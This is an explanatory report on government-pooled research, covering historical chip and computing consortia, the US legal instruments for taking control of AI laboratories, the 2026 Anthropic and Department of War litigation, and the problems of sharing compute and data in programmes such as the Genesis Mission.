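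It is hard to say how much of this the merger caused. The project spent two or three times what the five companies could probably have spent on chip research each year, so money alone might explain much of the progress. The companies also had excellent quality control and rich parent groups that could pay for new factories. Sigurdson reports that some company insiders thought the project had helped only the equipment makers. The project also neglected microprocessors and other logic chips, which American companies turned to when they could no longer compete in memory. Fujimura (2009) reports in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* that when Japan's chip industry slumped in the 1990s, policymakers launched a series of consortia modelled on the VLSI project. Japan's share of the world market kept falling despite these consortia.

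### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987 in response to Japan's success. The Defense Department paid just under half of the budget. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at the shared facility in Austin, Texas. The staff tested manufacturing equipment and passed on what they learned. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and its members could do whatever research they liked on their own.

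One of its first aims was to shrink the lines on a chip in stages from 0.80 to 0.25 micrometres. It reached the 0.35-micrometre stage around 1993, roughly on schedule, and by then American chipmakers had won back much of their market share. But the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and demand had moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where Intel was strong. Meanwhile, South Korean companies were taking memory sales from Japan.

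SEMATECH's members disagreed about what to pool. In 1991 the consortium spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with equipment makers, up from under $30 million two years earlier. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had given up developing processes for more advanced chips to hand out grants.

### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow wanted to know how SEMATECH changed its members' research spending. They saw two possibilities. If membership committed firms to research that also benefits competitors, spending should rise, by at most the 1% of sales that members paid in. If it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone, spending should fall. They write a member's effective research as

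*RE* = *RI* + (1 + *λ*)*θS*

Here *RI* is what the member spends on its own research, *S* is the total that all members contribute, and *λ* is the government subsidy for each dollar contributed. The last term, *θ*, is how much a dollar of consortium research is worth to that member relative to a dollar of its own research.

When 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches their payments, each member gets effective research worth 28*θ*% of its sales, where *θ* is the value of a consortium dollar relative to a dollar of the member's own research. A member that wants no more effective research than before can cut its own spending by that amount, so its total spending, including the fee, falls by (28*θ* − 1)% of sales. If *θ* is 0.1, the fall is 1.8% of sales.

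Irwin and Klenow studied the accounts of 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993 (689 company-years). They compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members of Sematech, the American chip research consortium, controlling for each company's age, its share the year before, and fixed differences between companies and between years. Membership lowered the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. On members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, a fall of 1.4 points comes to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

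This cut was relative to non-members. Members' average ratio rose from 10.5% to 11.4% after 1988, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The estimate covers only six of the 14 members, because the others had larger businesses outside chips or were missing from the data for other reasons. Firms also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the method does not account for.

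If the estimate is right, the subsidy of about $100 million a year could have replaced only part of the lost private spending, leaving a shortfall of roughly $200 million. Whether this slowed progress depends on what research was dropped. If two companies had each planned to spend $10 million testing the same machine, and SEMATECH tested it once for both, they would save $10 million between them and lose nothing. If they had planned to test different machines, they would lose whatever the second test would have taught them. Companies might also do less research because rivals would share the results. Company accounts would show the same drop in spending in all these cases.

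Telling whether SEMATECH's members were avoiding duplication or making less effort would take records of individual projects or good measures of output. If they were avoiding duplication, members should have cancelled projects that closely matched work at SEMATECH or at another member, and should have introduced new generations of chips as early as before. If they were making less effort, they should have cancelled distinctive projects too and started to fall behind after a few years.

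Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether SEMATECH raised its members' labour productivity, because productivity varied too much from year to year. Their estimates of its effect on annual productivity growth ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 5.8, with standard errors of about 4 to 5 points. Profits are no better as a test, because any cut in research spending tends to raise them at first. Members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 points more than that of non-members, which was several times the saving on research, so something else was probably raising their profits as well.

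Less duplication is still the likelier explanation. SEMATECH specialised in equipment tests that chipmakers would otherwise have repeated. Of the five members that replied to Irwin and Klenow's poll, two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making their research more efficient, while three said it had not changed their total spending. This is evidence that members saved money, but it doesn't show whether chips improved any sooner.

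### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

By the late 1960s Soviet institutes had designed many computers, most of which could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved the same problem with System/360, a family of large and small machines that all ran the same software, which it began delivering in 1965. In December 1967 the Soviet leadership ordered a single compatible family, and by the end of 1969 officials had decided to base it on IBM's design. Several designers objected, including Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 was the leading Soviet scientific computer. Some of them preferred a partnership with the British company ICL.

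The programme, called the Unified System, gave the Soviet Union and its East European allies a common design. Countries kept their own factories and divided up the products, with Bulgaria, for instance, specialising in disk drives. The engineers had no licence or help from IBM, so they studied its machines, manuals and software and reproduced the computers' functions with their own components. This let Soviet users run a huge number of programs written for IBM machines.

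The Soviet Union began producing its main models around 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries. By then IBM had moved on to System/370, and Soviet versions of that followed from about 1977. The programme therefore produced compatible computers in large numbers without closing the gap. Meanwhile, American companies outside the mainframe business had developed minicomputers and the microprocessor, which Soviet engineers also copied later.

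The decision to copy only partly explains the lag. Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips and disk drives, which would have held back domestic designs as well. The government also kept some other lines open. The BESM-6 stayed in production until 1987, and Lebedev's institute designed a new series, Elbrus, mainly for military use. But most civilian computing now depended on IBM's choices, which Soviet engineers could learn about only after IBM had made them.

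### How the Fifth Generation lost its bet

MITI began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, when Japanese companies were overtaking the Americans in memory chips and wanted to stop following IBM. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at 54.15 billion yen and its staff at around 100 young engineers. Companies and national laboratories lent them to a new central body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). The companies also built the prototypes but kept their commercial computers out of the project. Fujitsu and Hitachi went on selling mainframes that could run IBM software.

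In *Aim of the Project*, ICOT described logical inference from stored knowledge as the core function of future computers. It therefore chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given a list of people and their parents, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find their grandparents without further instructions.

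ICOT also decided to build special hardware. An ordinary computer passes instructions and data between memory and processor through a narrow channel, and many researchers thought this made it unsuitable for doing many things at once. Ringwood explains in *Metalogic machines* why it was appealing to start with a language suited to parallel work, then design the hardware below it and the applications above it. The danger was that both would depend on the choice of language.

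The first ICOT machines, from the mid-1980s, ran a version of Prolog, the best-known logic language. They were fast for their time, but a specialised computer keeps its lead only if its designers improve it as quickly as other companies improve ordinary ones. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they would catch up with a special machine that started out five times faster in about three and a half years, less time than ICOT might need to design and build a replacement. Intel, Sun and other companies could spread the cost of each new processor over far more customers than ICOT had. Other researchers also wrote better compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions), which made Prolog run well on standard workstations.

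ICOT hoped to regain the advantage by using hundreds of processors at once. That required a new language, KL1, which suited parallel machines but lacked Prolog's automatic backtracking, the ability to return to an earlier choice and try another when a line of reasoning fails. Backtracking was one of the features that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

By 1992 the parallel machines had reached about 150 million logical inferences a second, which was within ICOT's planned range and more or less on time. But the applications were demonstrations, and customers had little reason to buy an unfamiliar machine when a workstation could run their existing software. In a follow-up project, Japanese researchers made KL1, the original project's own language, run on ordinary Unix computers, so it no longer needed the original project's hardware.

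Defenders of the Fifth Generation project judge it as research. In *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, Ueda (2018), a participant who designed the language behind KL1, describes logic programming as the project's working hypothesis and the parallel machine as an attempt at a new kind of general-purpose computing. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, understood its goals as tools for knowledge processing and highly parallel hardware to run them, and ICOT built both. ICOT also made a lasting contribution to the theory of programs that run many reasoning processes at once, and it trained young engineers in parallel computing.

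That is a reasonable defence of the project as computer science, but not of its effect on the speed of AI research. ICOT was also right that AI would need massively parallel hardware, but the hardware that succeeded came from graphics chips designed for video games. It ran neural networks, which learn from data, instead of programs written in logic.

### The British and American responses

Britain and the United States both reacted to the Fifth Generation in 1983, and neither copied its central institute. Britain's Alvey Programme spent £200 million of public money and £150 million from industry. Its directorate chose priorities in chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interfaces. Companies and universities formed about 200 joint projects but kept their own laboratories, staff and products. The committee that proposed the programme had wanted the state to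 pay up to 90% of the cost of some work, but the government generally paid companies half.

Many Alvey projects reached their technical goals, and researchers who had hardly known one another learned to work together. But the programme failed in its larger aim of making British companies more competitive. ICL already relied on Fujitsu for advanced chips, and Fujitsu bought control of ICL in 1990. A Franco-Italian group took over Inmos, Britain's best-known chip company, in 1989. Japanese and American companies had kept investing far more, and Alvey had no money for the factories and marketing that might have turned its research into sales.

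The American Strategic Computing Initiative had more money and a clearer customer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, planned to demonstrate a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It intended these projects to create demand for better chips, parallel computers and AI software, which it funded at the same time. DARPA centralised the budget and planning, while universities and companies did the work under separate contracts.

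The programme did not integrate its parts as planned. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour, but it still had trouble with shadows and changes in the road surface, and DARPA soon wound the vehicle project down. Also in 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his small team in Germany used computer vision to drive a van at up to 96 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway. His task was easier because motorways are smooth and predictable, but he had far fewer resources.

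Some of DARPA's other work lasted longer. The Navy put a planning system into use at its Pacific Fleet headquarters, and DARPA's support for parallel computers contributed to a larger federal programme in the 1990s. Like ICOT's machines, the specialised computers that many American AI researchers had been using lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations in the late 1980s. DARPA could drop failing lines of research more easily than ICOT because it had never based its whole programme on one programming language.

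### Evidence from 145 Japanese consortia

Famous programmes are not a representative sample. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) instead covers government-sponsored Japanese consortia formed between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of which had usable data. (Mariko Sakakibara is not the Sakakibara who wrote about the VLSI project.) With help from the Japanese Patent Office, Branstetter and Sakakibara identified the kinds of patent that matched each consortium's goals. They counted participants' patents in those fields before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar companies that had not joined.

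Participants' patenting rose more than that of the other companies. Some versions of the analysis suggest large gains, but in the strictest, which allows for fixed differences between companies and projects, the increase in US patents is around 5%. This is evidence for pooling, but the effect is modest. Patents are also an imperfect measure of speed. Many consortia had to own the patents from their joint work, which gave companies a reason to delay applications until a project ended, and patenting did rise again around that time.

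Consortia did better when their members worked in similar technical fields, so that each could use what the others learned. They seemed to do worse when members competed for the same customers, though the evidence for this was weaker. Projects closer to basic research also had better results. Budget size made little difference, although Branstetter and Sakakibara had only rough data on how much each company spent.

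Their finding most relevant to a merged laboratory is that more centralised consortia did not do measurably better or worse. They measured centralisation by asking research managers whether a consortium had a central laboratory, how much of the work took place there and how tightly administrators controlled the project. They had answers for only 53 consortia and relied on managers' impressions, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result still counts against the idea that putting everyone in one laboratory is the main source of any gain.

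The earlier *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) also found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it, whereas spending fell at SEMATECH. Pooling may therefore encourage some companies to do more research and allow others to do less, depending on what they share.

### Catching up and choosing a direction

The cases offer some evidence that merged programmes are better at following a known path than at choosing a new one. Engineers in the VLSI project and SEMATECH knew that progress meant finer lines, fewer defects and cheaper chips. They could misjudge one method and still benefit from the rest of the work. ICOT had to guess what kind of computer people would want in ten years, and it built most of its programme on that guess.

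Several cases don't fit this pattern well. JESSI, a European chip consortium launched in 1989 with an initial budget of about $3.5 billion, was also trying to catch up, yet Sigurdson notes that Europe's market share fell in the first half of the 1990s. The Soviet Union chose the best-known path and still stayed years behind. Catching up is also easier than inventing, whether or not research is merged, because the leader has already shown what works, so the VLSI project might have looked just as successful if MITI had given the same money to five separate companies.

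Branstetter and Sakakibara's result on basic research also seems to suggest the opposite, since the path is least known in basic research. The difference may be how much a programme depends on a single answer. Companies can pool basic knowledge, such as how impurities affect silicon, and still use it to design different products. ICOT, however, chose one language, KL1, for everyone. It funded companies to build five different versions of its parallel machine, but all five ran KL1, so the variety in hardware could not correct a wrong choice of language.

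## By what means could a government take control of private AI laboratories?

The United States has no law written for taking over an AI company. Officials who wanted control would have to ask Congress for new powers or rely on existing ones, most of which date from the Second World War and the early Cold War. Some existing powers can change who owns a company and others can redirect chips or electricity, but very few could bring together the researchers of two rival laboratories.

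### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to turn private industry towards military needs. Congress has to renew the Act's main powers every few years.

The best-known power is the priority order, which requires a company to accept a contract and fill it before other customers' orders. The government can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. If Nvidia had promised processors to two laboratories, for example, officials could send all of them to one. That laboratory would have more processors only because the other had fewer, and an order to Nvidia could not speed up the factories in Taiwan that make most of its advanced chips.

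Priority orders are much less useful for obtaining research. The Act excludes employment contracts, so officials could not use it to assign researchers to a project. Commerce Department rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. The government would therefore have a stronger case for demanding an existing model than a new one. Even with an existing model, the company could argue that its limits on use were part of its regular terms.

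An existing model would also go out of date quickly. In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier laboratory, imagines the government forcing a company to hand over a model, which competitors overtake within a few months. If officials then demanded an equally capable model that never refused military requests, they would struggle to specify it, because nobody can fully predict the results of training. This is a real problem for priority orders, which suit products that a company already knows how to make.

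Another part of the Act lets the government offer loans, grants and purchase commitments, and install its own equipment in private plants. Officials could use it to pay for new chip factories or power stations. That would add to the country's total resources but leave the laboratories separate.

The Act's voluntary agreements come closest to pooling. Rival companies that share plans or divide up work risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of cooperation between competitors. Under a voluntary agreement, they can cooperate with legal protection if the government follows these steps:

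1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
2. Officials and companies draft the agreement at meetings that the government supervises and records.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. Companies that act within the agreement can then use it as a defence against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims. It lasts for up to five years, and the government can renew it.

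The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. AI laboratories could in principle use one to share computing power, experimental results or staff. They could also use one to limit development, so it would not necessarily speed up research. Joining is voluntary, so a laboratory that thought it was ahead could refuse.

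### Buying or taking the property

The US government can buy a company from willing owners if Congress provides the money. If the owners refuse, the Fifth Amendment allows it to take private property for public use in return for "just compensation", which normally means market value. Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion at its listing price.

A taking could cover shares, buildings and chips. It could probably also cover model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Researchers could still resign and take their unwritten know-how with them.

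A wartime law allowed President Wilson to take over the US railways in December 1917 without buying them. Shareholders kept their property and received payments based on past profits. A single federal administration fully consolidated the railways, sharing freight cars and terminals between lines that had been competitors. The companies regained control in 1920.

President Truman ordered the seizure of most US steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is strongest when Congress has approved his action and weakest when he goes against its wishes.

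Two laws of the time allowed some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. One, a section of the Defense Production Act, lapsed in 1953. The other, a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses certain orders for goods Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Whether a trained AI model counts as such goods is an open question.

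jhallard assumes that a sufficiently determined government would change whatever law stood in its way. Congress could indeed do so. But *Youngstown* makes it much harder for a president to act alone, and passing a law takes time, during which researchers could leave and investors could sell.

### Equity stakes

An equity stake alone pools nothing. Its effect on research depends on the conditions attached and on whether the company receives new money.

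The government acquired its Intel stake mostly by taking shares in exchange for grants that Congress had already funded. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters and dropped profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to earlier grants. It therefore became a part-owner while giving up some of the influence it already had.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would put half the stock of the largest AI companies in a public fund. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it would collect the shares through a one-time tax and give the fund voting rights and board seats. Buying half of Anthropic at its November valuation would instead cost the government about $750 billion. The companies would probably challenge the tax in court as an uncompensated taking.

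The Sanders fund could in theory encourage rival companies to pool their research. It would own half of each company, so it would profit less from competition between them and could press them to stop duplicating work. But the companies would still have separate managers and other shareholders, and antitrust law would still limit what they could share.

A government could also take stakes in companies that agree to it. Lichtenberg writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calling it "a partnership in this revolution". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned the same day that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power.

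A voluntary deal could speed up one company's research if the government paid cash for newly issued shares. OpenAI would have a use for the money, since its internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The gain would come from the extra funding, which a loan or a large contract could also provide. Buying existing shares from investors would add nothing to the company's research budget.

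### Contracts and government-owned laboratories

In a research contract, the government can specify the work, pay in stages and require security clearances. It usually gets broad rights to software whose development it fully funded. Software that a company developed with its own money normally comes with a commercial licence, so buying access to a frontier model does not transfer the weights.

For greater control, the government can use a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, as it did at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy still runs most of its national laboratories this way. The government can also replace the contractor without rebuilding the laboratory. When the University of California's long-running contract at Los Alamos ended in 2006, most employees moved to the new operator and kept working at the same site.

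A government could pool publicly owned chips and staff from several companies under one research director, and the companies could stay private. They would have to lend their people and know-how, though, and might hold back the best of both while they were still competing elsewhere. The US government also lacks an AI laboratory comparable to the leading private ones. Its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, instead builds on the national laboratories' existing computers and data.

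### The Department of War and Anthropic

Anthropic showed the limits of contractual pressure in 2026, when it refused terms that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, considered essential. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

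In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, excluding it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the company's usage restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since they implied that Anthropic was both essential to national security and a danger to it.

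Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department did not carry out its threat to compel supply. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that on 4 March Anthropic received two letters declaring it a supply chain risk under different laws, so it had to challenge them in separate courts.

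Anthropic largely won in California. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth's wider ban on contractors had no basis in statute, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department deployed it.

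But Anthropic lost its claim under *Youngstown*. Lin ruled that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies to stop using a product. The government may still choose its own suppliers, a much narrower power than seizing a steel mill.

The company also lost in Washington on 25 September, when a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement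 supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

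The government did not obtain chips, weights, researchers or the clause it wanted from this dispute. The $200 million agreement gave it little leverage because, spread over two years, the money was worth about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was nearly $47 billion in May. Hegseth's ban on contractors was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the California court that restoring the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate.

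Such a loss would leave Anthropic with less to spend on computing power, so the pressure could slow its research without helping other laboratories, except perhaps by sending them customers. It could also make competitors more willing to accept military terms, as Henderson feared. The government still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April the company discussed its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

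### Secrecy orders and nuclear law

The government can also restrict what researchers tell one another. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts a year at a time, and the owner can claim compensation. Several thousand such orders are in force, but they have limited effect on AI because they mainly apply to inventions for which someone has sought a patent, and frontier laboratories can keep training methods as trade secrets instead.

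Ordinary classification is also limited to information that the government owns, controls or has produced, or that others have produced for it. A private laboratory's own research normally falls outside those categories until the company takes on government work.

Nuclear law goes much further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement treat information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no government contract. People often call such information "born secret". The 1946 Act also nationalised the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that could produce it.

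These Acts do not cover AI research in general, although a model that produced nuclear weapons designs could raise problems under them. Congress could write a similar law for training methods or model weights. The nuclear law is an imperfect guide because the government had built the bomb programme before Congress made its control permanent. An AI law would impose secrecy on private companies that already have employees and customers around the world.

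Secrecy might stop a foreign rival from copying an American discovery, but it could also prevent one American laboratory from learning from another, and it does not by itself merge laboratories. To get the benefits of pooling research, a government would have to clear researchers from several companies to share the same secrets.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating task force, on 4 October and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying Anthropic's exclusion.

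The White House has released little detail, but the Hindustan Times describes the reported charter. The group has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report would be due by 1 February 2027. The group will also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

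The task force's reported duties do not include running research, buying chips or assigning computing power, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. It could recommend a national project, but the president or Congress would have to create one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the lack of congressional backing for the task force's strategy. Because of *Youngstown*, that backing would matter far more if the task force recommended taking private property.

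### What the instruments can reach

To fully merge laboratories without the companies' consent, the government would need a new law, money for compensation and researchers willing to stay. If the companies consented, it could use existing law to pool some chips and staff through a voluntary agreement or a government-owned laboratory.

| Instrument | Shares | Chips | Model weights | Staff | Research direction |
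|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | No | Yes, by changing who gets them | Possibly access to an existing model | No | Very little |
| Production incentives | Only as part of a wider deal | Can add supply | No | No | Only for funded work |
| Voluntary agreement | No | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree |
| Equity stake alone | Yes | No | No | No | Only through votes or other attached rights |
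| Taking under a statute | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, if enough staff stay |
| Research contract | No | Can reserve capacity | Depends on the licence | No, but can require clearances | Yes, for the paid work |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | No | Yes, those the state buys | Usually those the state pays to create | Through the contractor, with their consent | Yes |
| Secrecy orders | No | No | Can restrict disclosure, not transfer ownership | Can limit what they share | Indirectly |
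| Exclusion from government supply | No | No | No | No | Only by financial pressure |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | No | Recommendations only |

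## How do national programmes share compute and data?

A government with computers at several sites can fairly easily run a separate job at each one. Training a single AI model across sites is much harder, and national programmes mostly don't attempt it. They also share data, which raises legal as well as technical problems. The most ambitious American attempt to share both compute and data is the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is connecting its laboratories' computers and data so that scientists can use AI.

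### Why chips at different sites are hard to combine

In the usual training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of examples. The groups then average their calculated changes to the model, which keeps the copies identical, and start on the next batch. A large training run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times, so slow communication between the groups delays the whole run.

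If a model has *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each takes up *b* bits, then sending one full set of changes over a link with a capacity of *B* bits a second takes

*T* = *bN*/*B*

For a trillion parameters at 16 bits each and a link of 400 gigabits a second, *T* is 40 seconds. If each step takes ten seconds to calculate, chips that wait for the exchange will be idle four-fifths of the time. Inside one data centre, thousands of links carry the data at once. A single Nvidia H100 chip can send 450 gigabytes a second to other chips in its server, nine times the capacity of the long-distance link.

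One solution is a much faster network. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but it owned the network and used its own chips at every site. Another solution is for the sites to exchange results less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites would calculate for 5,000 seconds before each 40-second delay, so the delays would take up less than 1% of the time.

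The company Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a ten-billion-parameter model on chips on three continents, though the model was far smaller than frontier models. DiLoCo also requires each site to have enough memory for a complete copy of the model, so two sites that are each too small to hold a model cannot use it to train that model together.

Chips from different makers cause further trouble. Among the Department of Energy's leading machines, Frontier in Tennessee uses AMD chips, Aurora in Illinois uses Intel's and Perlmutter in California uses Nvidia's. Researchers write most AI programs in frameworks such as PyTorch that run on all three, but engineers still have to retune the parts that most affect speed for each chip. If a training run combined different chips, the faster ones would also wait for the slower ones unless engineers gave the faster chips more of the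 work.

A shared pool of machine time can still be useful for small experiments, even if nobody could train one large model on it.

### Queues, reviews and priorities

Researchers using a shared supercomputer submit each job with a request for a number of chips and a length of time. A scheduling program starts the job when enough chips are free, which can take days for a large job. Many centres also stop any job after a day or two, so researchers have to save a long training run partway through and put it back in the queue.

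Before joining the queue, a team usually has to win an allocation of time. The Department of Energy gives out up to 60% of the time on its leading open-science machines through INCITE, an annual competition with expert review. Teams apply by early summer for time that starts the following January. This schedule suits planned simulations better than AI research. The next AI experiment often depends on last week's result, and a frontier laboratory can reassign its chips to a promising idea the same day.

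Officials can also put urgent work first. In March 2020 the US government, IBM and others formed a consortium that matched Covid-19 researchers with supercomputers and reviewed their requests within days. Darío Gil, who now runs the Genesis Mission, helped to lead it while he was IBM's head of research. The government could also try to claim private cloud capacity with a priority order under the Defense Production Act. Both approaches take machine time from other users.

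### Combining data without moving it

Large collections of data are slow to move. NASA and the Department of Energy plan to apply AI to more than 150 petabytes of space data, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Moving it all over a 400-gigabit-per-second link at full speed would take about five weeks.

Shared data may still be hard to combine. One laboratory might record temperatures in kelvin and another in Celsius, and either might leave out the instrument settings that explain an odd reading. Licences may limit who can use a dataset, and privacy law may forbid a hospital from sharing its records. Security classification is also difficult, because combining two harmless datasets can sometimes reveal a secret.

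The simplest remedy is a common catalogue, which records what data exist, where they are and how to request them. It works best when laboratories also agree on formats and labels. For sensitive data, a government can set up a secure enclave, a closed computer system where approved researchers run analyses and can take out only checked results. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has used one to study veterans' health records with the Department of Veterans Affairs.

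Federated learning goes further by sending the model to the data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the model's new parameters. A coordinator then combines them, usually by taking a weighted average:

*w* = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the set of parameters from hospital *k*, *nₖ* is its number of records, and *n* is the total across all hospitals. A hospital with 8,000 records therefore counts four times as much as one with 2,000. The coordinator sends the combined model back, and the hospitals repeat the process until the model stops improving.

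In 2021, 20 hospitals around the world reported using federated learning to predict how much oxygen Covid-19 patients would need. On average, the shared model predicted better than the models each hospital had trained alone. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the parameters, so the method is not perfectly private. It also works less well when hospitals have very different patients, because training at each site then changes the model in a different way.

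### The Genesis Mission's deadlines

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and sets the energy secretary a series of deadlines:

- 60 days (23 January 2026): list at least 20 scientific challenges that AI might help to solve.
- 90 days (22 February): identify the computers, storage and networks available.
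- 120 days (24 March): choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more from other agencies, universities and companies.
- 240 days (22 July): review which laboratories have robots that could carry out experiments under AI direction.
- 270 days (21 August): try to demonstrate a first working version of a shared platform on at least one challenge.

The energy secretary sets priorities within the Department of Energy, while the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. These agencies must use the platform for research on the chosen challenges, as far as existing law and budgets allow. The order does not move their staff or budgets to the department, and no company has to take part. This arrangement is therefore much closer to a shared facility with research grants than to Groves's command of the Manhattan Project.

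The department announced 26 challenges in February, from fusion power to new medicines, and the White House raised the number to 33 in July, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). Some of the new challenges depend on combining data from separate agencies. For example, health officials plan to study the causes of chronic disease by linking long-term patient studies with the Environmental Protection Agency's measurements of chemicals.

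### A common way into separate machines

The order calls the shared system the American Science and Security Platform. Its foundation for unclassified research is the American Science Cloud, which began before the Genesis Mission. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that Congress had provided $40 million for it four months before the order. He describes the cloud as a layer of software over the laboratories' existing machines and networks.

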